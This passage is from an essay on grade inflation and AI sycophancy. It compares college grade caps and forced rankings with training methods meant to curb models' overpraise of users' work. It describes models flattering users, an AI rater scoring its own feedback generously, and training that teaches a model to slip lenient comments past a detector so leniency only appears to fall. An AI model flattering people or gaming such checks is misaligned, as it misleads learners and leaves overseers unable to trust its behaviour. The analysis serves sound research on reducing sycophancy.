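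The company could reverse this sudden change within days because it still had the old version and didn't need anyone else's agreement to restore it. No college can return to its 2005 grading standards that way. The model's manner also changed enough in one step for people to notice, whereas a slow drift might be harder to catch. A trial compares a new version with the current one, so if each update were slightly warmer than the last and users slightly preferred it, every trial would favour release and no tester would notice anything wrong. We don't know whether this has happened to any model, but OpenAI's accounts show that its release process had until then included no test designed to detect it.

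### The same essays, marked by successive versions

The best evidence on how models change comes from Sunkavalli, who had older and newer versions of several models mark the same essays, three times each. Because the essays were the same, their quality can't explain any difference in marks. A positive figure means the newer version was more lenient. Ten points on the Brazilian scale are 1% of its range.

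| Change of version | Brazilian essays, points out of 1,000 | English essays, % of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.6 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | −2.0 |

Chance doesn't explain the Brazilian figures. If two versions marked alike, the newer would be as likely as the older to give any one essay the higher mark. Sunkavalli randomly flipped the signs of the differences in marks many times to see how large an average shift chance could produce, and all five real shifts were larger. Changing a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, moved its average mark by at most nine points.

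The shifts have no consistent direction. Two new versions were more lenient than their predecessors and three were more severe, with Sonnet shifting both ways in successive updates. Sonnet 4.6 was stricter than 4.5 on one set of essays and more lenient on the other. A school that switched between them from one year to the next would have seen its Brazilian students' marks fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation, even if their writing had not changed.

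If leniency rose steadily, as it does in grade inflation, most of the five version changes would be in the same direction, and they aren't. Still, five changes are too few to rule out a substantial trend in either direction. They average −11 points, but if we treat them as a random sample of version changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −135 to +114. All the models also ran on one company's servers, and Sunkavalli can't separate changes in a model from changes in the software that runs it.

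These results concern marks, and models that mark severely can still praise generously. Testing whether praise is growing would require a similar comparison of comments, with successive versions given the same essays from the same apparent authors. Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards, but sycophancy scores from different years show a trend only if the test stayed the same. The conflicting results for OLMo 3 showed how much the choice of test matters. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process only after the April 2025 update, so that process provides no baseline for its earlier models.

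If another model grades the replies, the grader has to stay the same as well as the questions. If the developer upgrades the grader, its severity may shift, as it did with Sunkavalli's markers, and the tested models would appear to become more or less sycophantic without having changed. A sound comparison would run the old and new versions of the tested model together and have one grader score both. This has to be done while the old version is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 before it could mark the English essays because the provider moved it to legacy status partway through the study.

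## Whether forced distributions and other institutional rules work

A teacher who marks strictly when nobody else does can lose students to easier courses, so some institutions impose strictness on everyone. The bluntest rule is a forced distribution, which limits the share of people who may receive each mark. Other rules cap the average mark, publish averages, make raters compare their marks in a meeting, or have outsiders do the marking. Limits on high marks usually lower marks, but the lower marks aren't necessarily more accurate. The two best-known American colleges to adopt such limits later dropped them.

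### Two limits from 2004

Princeton's faculty decided in 2004 that A-range grades (A-plus, A and A-minus) should make up no more than 35% of each department's course grades. That same year, Wellesley capped the average grade at 3.33, or a B-plus, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. Professors could exceed the cap for an unusually good class if they wrote to the administration to explain why.

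Wellesley provides the better evidence, because only some departments had to change. Average grades in economics and most of the sciences were already below the cap, while those in the humanities and the other social sciences were mostly above it. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, estimated the effect of the rule as

(change in affected departments) − (change in unaffected departments)

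The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed grades across the whole college, such as a stronger intake of students. It would mislead only if something else affected grades in one group of departments at about the same time.

By this measure, the cap lowered grades in the affected departments by 0.17 points, about a sixth of a letter grade. Straight As had made up about 29% of their grades, and the cap cut that share by 14 percentage points. B-range grades replaced them, while very low grades stayed as rare as before. The rule largely achieved its aim, although the affected departments' average rose slightly above the cap from spring 2006.

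Princeton's results are harder to interpret. The share of A-range grades fell from 47% in 2001–04 to 41.8% in 2010–13, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly, but stayed above the target. The steepest drop came in the two years before the policy took effect. A university committee that reviewed the policy in 2014 concluded that sustained conversation about grading might restrain grades as effectively as a numerical target. The faculty dropped the target that October and left each department to set its own standards.

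The later rise in grades is evidence against the committee's conclusion. A-range grades rose from 39.3% of the total in 2005 to 66.7% in 2024–25, according to the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*. Nearly all of that rise came after 2013. In *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026), Clarence Rowley, the engineering professor who chaired the committee, said it may have been "overly optimistic" to rely on departments. An economics professor said in the same article that the economics department's higher grades were accurate because students now have more help in producing excellent work, so students may have earned part of the rise.

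Harvard, which had no target, saw its share of flat As rise by 16 percentage points between 2005 and 2015. Princeton's share of A-range grades rose by only 2.5 points between 2005 and 2010–13. The comparison is rough because the two colleges count different grades over slightly different periods, but it suggests that Princeton's target held grades down for several years, even if it didn't cause the first drop.

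Grades also dipped at Wellesley in autumn 2003, while the faculty was still debating its cap, and at Harvard in autumn 2025, before the faculty had voted on one. Instructors evidently respond to attention, but those at Wellesley and Princeton may have been adjusting early to a rule they expected, so the dips don't show that discussion alone would have a lasting effect. A rule can also become less effective over time. Princeton's grades started rising again in 2009, with the target still in place, as the university monitored it less closely.

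### What the limits cost

After Wellesley's cap, students moved to departments the cap didn't affect. Butcher and colleagues estimate that enrolment in the affected courses fell by about 18.6% relative to the others, and the number of students majoring in the affected departments by about 30%. Advanced courses in the same departments, which the cap didn't cover, showed no such fall, so a general loss of interest in those subjects probably doesn't explain the change.

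The subtraction probably overstates how many students the affected departments lost, because a student who leaves an affected course usually joins an unaffected one. If two departments start with 100 students each and ten switch from one to the other, the gap between them is 20, although only ten have left. If the two groups of departments were equal in size, the affected departments would actually have lost about 9% of their enrolment.

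The cap also gives better evidence than the correlations described earlier on whether lower grades reduce professors' ratings, because it lowered grades without giving professors any obvious reason to teach worse. Their average rating in the affected departments fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale. The share of students who would "strongly recommend" the professor fell by five percentage points from about 61%, and the share who would not recommend the professor rose from about 5% to just over 7%. Some students may have blamed professors for the college's rule, but the result still supports teachers' belief that strict marking makes them less popular. A college that caps grades should therefore expect lower ratings when it decides on promotions.

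In the affected departments, Black students' grades fell by 0.36 points, about twice the average drop, and those of students with the lowest verbal test scores fell by 0.30. Butcher and colleagues think the old grades hid differences between students because almost everyone was near the top of the scale. If so, the wider gaps are useful because they show the college who needs help. The researchers also mention that greater pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse.

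The main drawback of Princeton's policy was stress. The committee found no measurable harm to graduates' chances of employment or further study, according to Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014). Princeton Alumni Weekly mentions one exception, students training as military officers, whose first postings depend on a ranking by grade average. But students felt they were competing for a limited supply of As, and many mistook the departmental target for a quota in every course. Students at other universities used the policy to discourage applicants from choosing Princeton.

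Removing the target doesn't seem to have ended students' stress. Rowley told Cipriano that students are more focused on grades now than when he was an undergraduate. A molecular biologist with 31 years at Princeton said they seem more pressured than ever, because a B feels like a greater insult when most grades are As. These are impressions, but they fit the earlier account of the ratchet.

A college that limits grades stops its own teachers from pushing one another's grades up, but it still competes with colleges that don't limit them. Princeton had hoped that its rivals would follow, but no other Ivy League university did. Wellesley's students worried about online job applications that reject anyone with an average below 3.5. Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* reports that Wellesley, like Princeton, later rolled back its policy.

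### Publishing the averages

Cornell's Faculty Senate voted in April 1996 to publish each course's median grade online and print it on transcripts, rather than limit the grades teachers could give (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009, *Grade Information and Grade Inflation*). An employer who can see that half the class got an A should be less impressed by an A from that class, and teachers would then have less reason to give so many.

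Cornell put the medians online about a decade before adding them to transcripts. The Cornell Daily Sun (2007) reported that they would first appear on the transcripts of students entering in 2008. Until then, students could use the website to find lenient courses, while employers reading their transcripts saw only the high grades. Visits to the site rose sharply when students were choosing courses. As Butcher and colleagues summarise it, the result was that more students chose leniently graded courses and grade inflation at Cornell accelerated.

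A shift like this raises the average even if no teacher becomes more lenient. Suppose two courses have 100 students each, with average grades of 3.6 and 3.2, so that the overall average is 3.4. If 30 students move to the easier course and each course keeps its average, the overall average rises to

(130 × 3.6 + 70 × 3.2) / 200 = 3.46

In *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, Bar and Zussman (2005) set out to test a model that predicts the most talented students are less drawn to lenient courses than their classmates are. If so, publishing medians makes grades less informative in a second way, because weaker students move to lenient courses and may end up with higher grades than the most talented students, who stay where marking is strict.

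Cornell stopped printing median grades 15 years after it began, according to the blog NeuroDojo (2024). The evidence doesn't show that publishing averages must fail. A college that put them only on transcripts would tell employers which courses are lenient without giving students a list to choose from, though students would probably compile their own.

Showing averages to teachers can also backfire. Occidental College, a small college in Los Angeles, began telling instructors each semester how grades compared across the campus. Grades then rose by 0.08 points more in previously strict courses than in previously lenient ones, according to *Information and Inflation*. Instructors apparently moved towards the average. This made grading more consistent between courses, which has some value, but it brought strict instructors closer to lenient ones rather than to any trusted standard.

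### Harvard's cap

In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted by 458 to 201 to limit flat As. From autumn 2027, an instructor with *N* undergraduates in a class may give at most

0.2*N* + 4

of them an A, with no limit on A-minuses. A class of 10 may have 2 + 4 = 6 As, or 60%, and a class of 100 may have 20 + 4 = 24, or 24%. Harvard's Subcommittee on Grading's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) explains the extra four As by noting that small courses often attract advanced and highly motivated students.

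Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, thought the extra four As were too generous. He calculated that if every instructor used the full allowance, As would fall only from 77% to 71% of grades in classes of up to 12 students, but from 61% to 27% in larger ones. *An Improved Grade Cap Amendment* (Schwartz, 2026) proposed a limit of 0.2*N* + 0.6√*N*, rounded up, for a class of *N* students. He modeled each class as a random draw from a college in which a fifth of students deserve an A, so the number of deserving students averages 0.2*N*, with a standard deviation of √(*N* × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4√*N*. Adding 1.5 standard deviations and rounding up gives about 95% of classes enough As for their deserving students.

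| Class size | As under Harvard's cap | As under Schwartz's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (100%) | 3 (60%) |
| 10 | 6 (60%) | 4 (40%) |
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 7 (35%) |
| 100 | 24 (24%) | 26 (26%) |

The faculty kept the original formula. By 498 votes to 157 it also replaced the grade average with an average percentile rank for deciding honours and prizes within the college. A student who ranks *r*th from the bottom in a class of *n* gets

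(*r* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

and students with the same grade share the average of their ranks. Suppose instructors give every A they are allowed and an A-minus to everyone else. In a class of 10, an A is then worth a percentile rank of 72% and an A-minus 17%. In a class of 100, an A is worth 88% and an A-minus 38%. A small class therefore offers a better chance of an A but a heavier penalty for missing one. The subcommittee hopes that this will discourage students from choosing small classes just for the grades. It also encourages instructors to submit their underlying scores, which would separate students with the same letter grade.

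Instructors can escape both rules by grading a course as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The faculty rejected only an additional "SAT+" grade that would have let such courses recognise outstanding work, by 364 votes to 292. Wellesley's experience suggests that dropping letter grades has a drawback. In 2014 the college made courses pass/fail for students in their first semester, while instructors kept recording letter grades privately. *Making the (Letter) Grade*, by Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, found that those grades fell by 0.13 points. Students may have worked less once the grades stopped counting, though they also chose more courses in science and mathematics, where grades are lower.

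The main argument for Harvard's cap is that it stops the upward ratchet of grades for every instructor at once. The subcommittee expects that urging restraint alone would fail in the long run. Susanna Rinard (2026), who teaches a Harvard course on happiness, voted for the cap although she expects it to increase exam anxiety. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, she points out that the share of As in Harvard's philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% ten years later, and that grades would become meaningless if this continued. The Harvard economists Furman and Laibson (2026) also defend the cap in *60 Percent of Grades at Harvard Were A's. Enough Is Enough*, but say that whether it improves education depends on much more than Harvard's own decisions.

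Opponents object most to the competition that the cap may cause. Richard Thomas, a classicist, says in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* that students in classes of 20 or fewer should learn together, and that an imposed distribution will set them against one another. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap, agrees that it discourages group work but thinks it is still worthwhile. Foster, in *The Managed University*, compares the new supply of As to water rationed in a dry year. In a student survey, 85% of respondents rejected the cap. Some students fear that graduate schools won't make allowances for lower grades. Princeton's experience is reassuring on that point, though the managers in Pu and colleagues' experiment adjusted only partly.

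The cap has no results yet but is already changing how some instructors mark. Claybaugh has urged instructors to treat it as an absolute maximum from autumn 2026, a year early. In theatre, dance and media courses, where 91% of undergraduates have been getting flat As, some instructors have adopted stricter rubrics, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (2026). Peter Simpson, who teaches acting through movement, now gives more weight to weekly writing, attendance and punctuality. He worries that his best performer could get a B while a less creative student who meets every requirement does better. His grades would then be stricter and easier to justify but less accurate as a measure of acting.

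Harvard will review the policy after three years. A Dartmouth faculty committee is due to report on grade inflation in winter 2027, according to The Dartmouth's *Committee on Organization and Policy creates faculty committee to investigate grade inflation* (2026).

### How a quota misjudges a strong class

A limit on marks controls their distribution, which is easy to observe, but not their accuracy. In the notation of the previous section, a class's average mark is the quality of its work, *Q*, plus the marker's leniency, *L*. A rule that fixes every class's average at 66 therefore forces

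*L* = 66 − *Q*

If a rule fixes the class average at 66, a teacher whose class deserves an average of 60 has to be six marks too lenient, and one whose class deserves 72 has to be six marks too severe. If 66 is only a cap, the first teacher can give the lower marks the class deserves, but the second still has to be too severe.

Harvard's cap has the same effect on As. Suppose two classes have 100 students each, and an exam board with a fixed standard would give As to 40 students in the strong class and 10 in the ordinary one. Both teachers are lenient and would each give 60 As without a cap, so under the cap they each give the 24 it allows. Assume that each teacher ranks the students perfectly, so the As go to the best.

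| | Strong class | Ordinary class | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who deserve an A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| As without a cap | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Wrong grades without a cap | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| As with the cap | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Wrong grades with the cap | 16 | 14 | 30 |

With the cap, the two classes get 48 As in total, close to the 50 they deserve. But 16 students in the strong class miss an A they earned, and 14 in the ordinary class get one they didn't earn. An employer would be wrong to treat As from the two classes as equal. The 25th-best student in the strong class gets an A-minus, while the 24th-best student in the ordinary class gets an A for worse work.

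Still, the cap cuts the number of wrong grades by more than half. A quota can be unfair to strong classes yet more accurate overall than unrestrained leniency, depending on how lenient teachers were before and how much classes differ. If the teacher of the ordinary class gave only the 10 As students had earned, only the 16 errors in the strong class would remain. But Schwartz expects instructors to drift up to the maximum because students will come to expect it.

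A large class is rarely this strong by chance. If a fifth of all students deserve an A and 100 of them are assigned to a class at random, the number who deserve one averages 20 with a standard deviation of four, so 40 would be five standard deviations above the average. A small excess is more common, and about one in eight classes of 100 would have more than 24 deserving students. In a class of 10, where the cap allows six As, the chance that seven or more students deserve one is below one in a thousand.

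Selection is the bigger problem for a grade cap. The Harvard Crimson editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) cites Mathematics 55 and Physics 16, which only very well-prepared students take, and the Harvard-Radcliffe Orchestra, whose members must pass an audition. The editorial argues that Harvard has confused a common standard with a common distribution. Schwartz replies that most students eventually take advanced classes in their own subject, so an A there should mean standing out among advanced students.

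They disagree about what an A means. The subcommittee treats mastery as absolute and distinction as relative, and it reserves the flat A for distinction. The 16 students have no complaint if an A means only that a student did unusually well in her class, but the grade is wrong if it is supposed to show how good her work was. Transcript readers will probably take it as a measure of the work, since they can't see who else was in the class. But the loss is limited because all 16 can still get an A-minus, which certifies full mastery.

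The percentile rank is harsher on students in strong classes. Ranks in any class average 50%, so an average student in Mathematics 55 would get the same rank as an average student in a much easier course.

The subcommittee recommends softening the cap by letting two courses share their As, for example when one is a harder version of the other. In the worked example, the ordinary class could give its 14 spare As to the strong class, which would then have 38 for its 40 deserving students, so only two grades would be wrong. But the instructors would have to agree on the transfer before students register, when they haven't seen any of the work. To share the As accurately, they would need independent evidence of how strong each class was. If the college had such evidence for every class, it could use it to correct the grades directly.

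### Limits on ratings at work

When managers rate everyone highly, a good year and a mediocre one earn the same bonus, so employees have little reason to work hard. A forced distribution can restore the reward for effort. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which supervisors rated workers whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Some supervisors could rate as they liked, while others had to give different grades to different workers. Productivity was about 6–12% higher under the forced distribution, though the benefit was less clear when participants had already worked under the freer system.

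The benefit became a harm when workers could easily sabotage one another. If only one of two workers can get the top bonus, the one slightly behind can overtake his colleague by producing more or by ruining some of her work. Without a quota, ruining her work gains him nothing. Loberg, Nueesch and Foege (2021) note that the participants solved their tasks individually. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a more common risk in offices, that an employee will harm a colleague just by not helping.

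Some companies have gone further and fired the lowest-rated employees each year. Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith simulated 30 years of this policy, varying factors such as how many people the company fired, how reliable its ratings were and how well it chose replacements. The workforce's average potential improved in every scenario, but most of the gain came early. According to a Newswise summary, the improvement was about 16% a year for the first two years, fell to 2% in the sixth and 1% in the tenth, and stopped after the twentieth.

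The gains shrink as the weakest employees leave. In the first year, the lowest-rated tenth may include many people who are much weaker than a typical recruit. Once most of them have gone, the remaining employees are more alike, and who comes last depends increasingly on errors in the ratings. The company then fires people who are no worse than their replacements. The simulation didn't include the harm from low morale or the cost of recruiting replacements, so the policy probably stops being worthwhile before improvement stops.

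Microsoft ended forced ranking in 2013, when its head of human resources told staff that the company wanted more teamwork and collaboration. That fits the sabotage result, but it is one company's decision and doesn't show how the ranking had affected performance.

The US Army limits top ratings without firing everyone at the bottom. Evans, Bae and Roy describe a rule that officers must give top evaluations to fewer than 49% of the subordinates they rate. The limit keeps top ratings scarce, but it doesn't ensure that the best officers get them. Evans and colleagues found from promotion results that seniority plays a significant part in who gets top ratings. A rater with too few top evaluations to give has to choose somehow, and seniority is easy to see and defend.

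Applying the limit to small groups adds further errors. Suppose 40% of officers deserve a top evaluation, and each rater has ten subordinates and may give at most four top evaluations. By chance, about 37% of groups would contain five or more deserving officers, even though the limit is high enough for the Army as a whole. *Simulation-based analysis of a forced distribution performance appraisal system* (Evans and Bae, 2018) examines how far such a system can identify the best performers.

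### Calibration meetings

Many firms prefer calibration meetings, in which managers compare and justify the ratings they plan to give, then adjust any that look too high or too low. Unlike a quota, this process can let a strong team receive more high ratings if its manager brings good evidence.

A manager who expects such a meeting may rate more generously beforehand. In *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias*, Patterson (2023) ran an online experiment in which some supervisors expected a committee of their peers to discuss their ratings and others did not. Some supervisors in each group also received guidance on how to distribute their ratings. Those who expected a committee tended to be more lenient, especially towards low performers. They may have raised ratings to leave room for bargaining, or to avoid defending a harsh rating in front of colleagues.

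Patterson measured the ratings that supervisors prepared beforehand, so the meeting could still have corrected them, depending on what the managers knew. If each manager had added five marks, their ratings would agree and nobody would have a reason to object.

The guidance on distribution reduced leniency towards both low and high performers. For low performers, it also weakened the effect of expecting a committee. This supports using distributions as advice. A manager who knows that about a fifth of employees usually get the top rating can compare her own ratings with that share, and can still rate her team higher if it is exceptional. However, Princeton's target was also only advice, and students treated it as a quota.

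### Outside examinations

Having outsiders set and mark exams more completely removes the pressure that students can put on the person grading them, because the examiner never meets the student and gains nothing from giving her a high mark. England provides a large test of what happens when teachers grade instead, because the government cancelled school exams in 2020 and 2021 during the pandemic. The exam boards' published results show the share of A-level entries across the UK that received an A or A* (the two highest grades).

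| Year | Who decided the grades | A or A* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Examiners | 25% |
| 2020 | Mostly teachers | 39% |
| 2021 | Teachers | 45% |
| 2022 | Examiners, with lower grade boundaries | 36% |
| 2023 | Examiners, close to 2019 standards | 27% |

Students can't have improved enough in two years, during a pandemic, to explain a rise of 20 percentage points. But some teachers may have been lenient honestly, without trying to please anyone. A teacher with ten students who could each get an A on a good day may predict an A for all ten, though some of them would have a bad day in an exam. This is close to the uncertainty that Golman and Bhatia describe.

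In 2020 England's exam regulator tried to correct the A-level grades teachers had proposed, using a formula that relied heavily on each school's past results. The formula lowered nearly two-fifths of the grades. It imposed a forced distribution on each school, and like every such rule it could deny individuals the grades they deserved. An outstanding student at a school that had rarely produced top grades could lose hers because of how earlier students had done. For very small classes the formula relied on teachers' grades, so those classes escaped most of the correction, as they largely will at Harvard. After public protests the government abandoned the formula within days and let students keep their teachers' grades.

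Bringing back exams did not by itself restore the old standards. When students sat exams again in 2022, the regulator deliberately aimed for results about midway between those of 2019 and 2021. It returned close to the earlier standard only in 2023. An outside examiner removes the teacher's reasons for leniency, but someone still has to decide how good a script must be to earn an A.

A national exam board also has to watch the overall distribution of grades, but it doesn't have to give every class the same share. All the students answer the same questions, so if one school produces the 40 best scripts in the country, it can get 40 of the top grades. However, an exam covers only what students can show in a few hours, so it would suit Simpson's actors even less than his new rubric does.

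## Which changes to training work, and which institutional rules carry over

An instructor under Harvard's cap can't give everyone an A, and preference training seems to have a similar limit built in. A rater comparing two answers has to choose one, even if she likes both. Many developers also use group-relative scoring, in which the model writes several answers to one request and training subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Answers above the average become more likely and those below it less likely, so training can't reinforce all of them.

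This kind of ranking doesn't remove leniency. Suppose the chatbot writes four comments on our student's essay, and the reward model gives the two lenient ones a score of 1 and the two candid ones 0.5. The average is 0.75, so only the lenient comments score above average.

| Comment | Score | Score minus average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 | +0.25 | +1 |
| Lenient | 1 | +0.25 | +1 |
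| Candid | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Candid | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1 |

Subtracting the average still leaves the two lenient comments 0.5 ahead, so training makes both more likely. The subtraction removes only what all four scores share, which never affected training. If all four comments were lenient and scored the same, each would end up at zero and the model would stay as lenient as before.

Some developers also divide by the group's standard deviation, as in the last column, which can make a small bias worse. If the lenient comments scored 0.76 and the candid ones 0.74, the last column would be the same. A slight preference among raters would then push the model as hard as a strong one, at least when the comments differ in no other way.

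Group-relative scoring differs from Harvard's cap because it ranks the model's comments on one student's essay, whereas the cap ranks students. The winning comment can still call the essay excellent. Copying the cap would mean limiting how many essays the model may call excellent. A teacher could do this by giving the model 30 essays and allowing it at most ten top marks, though that would be as unfair to a strong class as any other quota. When a student pastes in a single essay, the conversation contains no classmates' essays to rank it against. The company could count top marks across all its users, but then her feedback would depend on who else had used the chatbot that day.

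### Penalising lenient comments

Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common. The same derivation works for lenient comments.

Let *m*_L be the average of e^(β*r*) over the starting model's lenient comments, and *m*_C the same average over its candid ones. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of a lenient comment by *m*_L / *m*_C. A penalty of *c* on every lenient comment multiplies the odds by a further e^(−β*c*), so that

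new odds = old odds × e^(−β*c*) × *m*_L / *m*_C

The odds stay the same when the last two factors multiply to 1, which requires

*c* = (1/β) log(*m*_L / *m*_C)

If *m*_L is smaller than *m*_C, training already makes the model less lenient and needs no penalty.

This penalty changes only the split between lenient and candid comments, and only by enough to return it to its starting point. Within each group, the better written comments still gain on the others exactly as they would have without the penalty. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other model that meets the limit on leniency is closer, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce.

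If the reward gap is 0.5 and rewards don't vary within each group, *m*_L / *m*_C is e^(0.5β), so the penalty is 0.5 for any β. With this penalty, a model that starts out lenient 30% of the time would stay at 30% instead of rising to 76% at β = 4.

When scores vary within the groups, subtracting the average gap can overshoot. In the earlier example, every lenient comment scores 1, while one candid comment in ten scores 2 and the rest score 0. The average gap is 0.8, but at β = 1 the formula gives a penalty of 0.51. A penalty of 0.8 would cut the lenient share from 30% to 24%. At β = 3 no penalty is needed, because the candid comments that score 2 already outweigh the lenient ones.

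The smallest penalty leaves in place any leniency the model had before preference training, which matters if much of the leniency comes from supervised fine-tuning. In the example with a gap of 0.5, reducing the share from 30% to 10% would require a penalty of 0.5 + 1.35/β, or about 0.84 at β = 4.

Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested the general idea in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe on about 400 examples to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result for best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. As N rose, feedback sycophancy (the gap between comments on poems the user likes and dislikes) grew with the ordinary reward, from a model called UltraRM,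 but shrank with the penalty.

The trial is encouraging, but Papadatos and Freedman only selected among a model's drafts, so the model had no chance to learn how to get around the probe. Another limitation is that feedback sycophancy measures favouritism, not leniency.

The hardest part of any penalty is detecting what to penalise. A developer can check factual answers against a key, but detecting undeserved praise for an essay requires a judgement of how good the essay is. Detecting false agreement isn't enough, because Vennemeyer and colleagues cite evidence that agreement and praise are separable even inside models. In pairs of one reply that the researchers had labelled excessive and one that they hadn't, their full formula scored the excessive reply higher 92% of the time. Adding up only the praise in each reply gave the excessive one a higher score 85% of the time, compared with about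 70% for GPT-5.4 as a judge. But the full formula requires information about the quality of the work and the ability of its author, which a company training on real users' essays usually doesn't have.

Training would also favor lenient comments that the detector misses. Suppose the detector initially misses half of the lenient comments, perhaps because they are softly worded. With a gap of 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 and β = 4, the lenient share would still rise from 30% to 64%, and the detector would miss nearly nine in ten of the lenient comments. A developer who checked the result with the same detector would think that leniency had fallen sharply.

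### Changing who rates

A company that trains on users' ratings of feedback they received could ask strangers to rate that feedback instead. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about authors is right, this would shrink the reward gap before optimisation could enlarge it. The change is easy to make, since the company only has to send each request to someone who didn't write it, but nobody has tested how much it helps.

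An independent rater is like an outside examiner without a mark scheme. Telling her an exam board gave the essay 50 would probably help more than telling her to be honest, because she could then see that a comment calling it excellent is wrong. Companies could do this only for essays that someone has already marked.

Another option is to replace human raters with a model that follows written principles. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this, since it traces the problem to people's preferences. Papadatos and Freedman found a little evidence for it. When they used Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI preferences, to pick comments, sycophancy fell even without a penalty. They suggest this may be because no human bias entered the data directly, or because the reward model was too small to learn to favour sycophancy. However, the assistant that other researchers had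 trained against this reward model was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from. Its comments on a poem became more positive 70% of the time when the user liked the poem, compared with 7% when she disliked it.

The AI raters that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery more than people did, and AI raters also tend to score AI feedback generously. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, OpenAI's o1 model and three researchers scored feedback on 90 students' explanations of computer code. The rubric had five criteria, including whether the feedback identified at least one flaw if the answer had any. The model still rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did. Its high scores were partly justified, because the researchers also rated its feedback above the average for the nine teaching assistants. The same paper cites Koutcheme and colleagues, who found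 that GPT-4 judged programming feedback more favourably than human experts did.

Written criteria therefore don't make an AI rater impartial, but some leave less room for taste. A rater asked whether feedback is helpful may reward a pleasant tone. If the rater is asked instead whether the feedback says that the second paragraph has no evidence, a person can check the answer, provided that someone competent has listed the essay's main faults.

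### Judging feedback by its results

People usually rate feedback before using it, and their ratings can be a poor guide to how much it helped them. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* describes a trial by Meyer and colleagues in which 459 secondary-school students revised an essay, some with feedback from GPT-3.5 and some with only a general instruction to revise. Students who got the feedback rated it 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the others rated the instruction. Their revisions were only 0.19 standard deviations better, and their next essays, on a new topic, were not significantly better. Feedback easily seems more useful than a bare instruction, which explains part of the contrast. Still, a company that trained a model on these ratings would have rewarded it for a much larger benefit than students got.

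OpenAI similarly admitted that, with its April 2025 update, it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a remedy called hindsight simulation. A real or simulated user acts on a chatbot's advice, for instance by buying a product, and a model simulates what happens next before a person or another model rates the advice. For our student, the chatbot's comments would be rated after she has revised the essay and seen its new mark. A compliment that led her to leave a weak argument alone would look worse by then.

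A developer could also reward feedback for how much it improves the work, instead of for how it is rated. *PsyScore* (2026) contains prompts that would make this possible. In one, a model plays a student who revises her essay, making only changes that the feedback suggests or implies. In another, a model marks an essay from 1 to 6. If the reward were the mark after revision minus the mark before, pure praise would get no reward, because the simulated student would have nothing to change. A lenient marker would do little harm. If it added a point to every essay, a rise from 3 to 3.5 would become a rise from 4 to 4.5, and the reward would be the same.

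This would favour useful suggestions but not necessarily stop overpraise. An obedient simulated student makes the same revision after reading "Excellent essay! Evidence in the second paragraph would make it even better" as after reading a candid comment, so both earn the same reward. A real student who reads that her essay is excellent may not bother to revise it. The model could also learn to write the missing sentences for the student to paste in, which would raise the mark without teaching her anything.

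*GoodPoint* (2026) evaluates comments on scientific papers partly by predicting whether authors would agree with and act on them. Action is better evidence that a comment is useful than a thumbs-up, since revising a paper takes work. Agreement is weaker evidence because it is approval from the person whose work is being judged. To guard against poor feedback that authors might accept, *GoodPoint* first checks each comment for accuracy, a constructive tone, a clear connection to the paper and a focus on what matters most.

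### Separating the author from the work

Consistency training aims to stop a model from commenting more warmly on a text when the user claims to have written it. A developer first asks the model to comment on an essay without saying who wrote it, then trains the model to give the same comment when the user adds, "I wrote this and I'm proud of it." The model generates its own training data, so this stage doesn't introduce raters' tastes.

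*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested two training methods on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. One trains the model to produce the same words with and without the suggestion, and the other trains it to have similar internal activity in both cases. Both made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to follow the suggestion. The first method did so without reducing accuracy on questions with no suggestion. It also worked better overall than training the model to imitate old answers from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, which suggests that developers should generate fresh examples for each new model.

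Wei and colleagues wrote artificial examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. According to Papadatos and Freedman, training on these examples reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on the kind of survey questions used in the examples, but not on questions about philosophy or politics. A developer who wants candid feedback on essays would probably have to include essays in the training.

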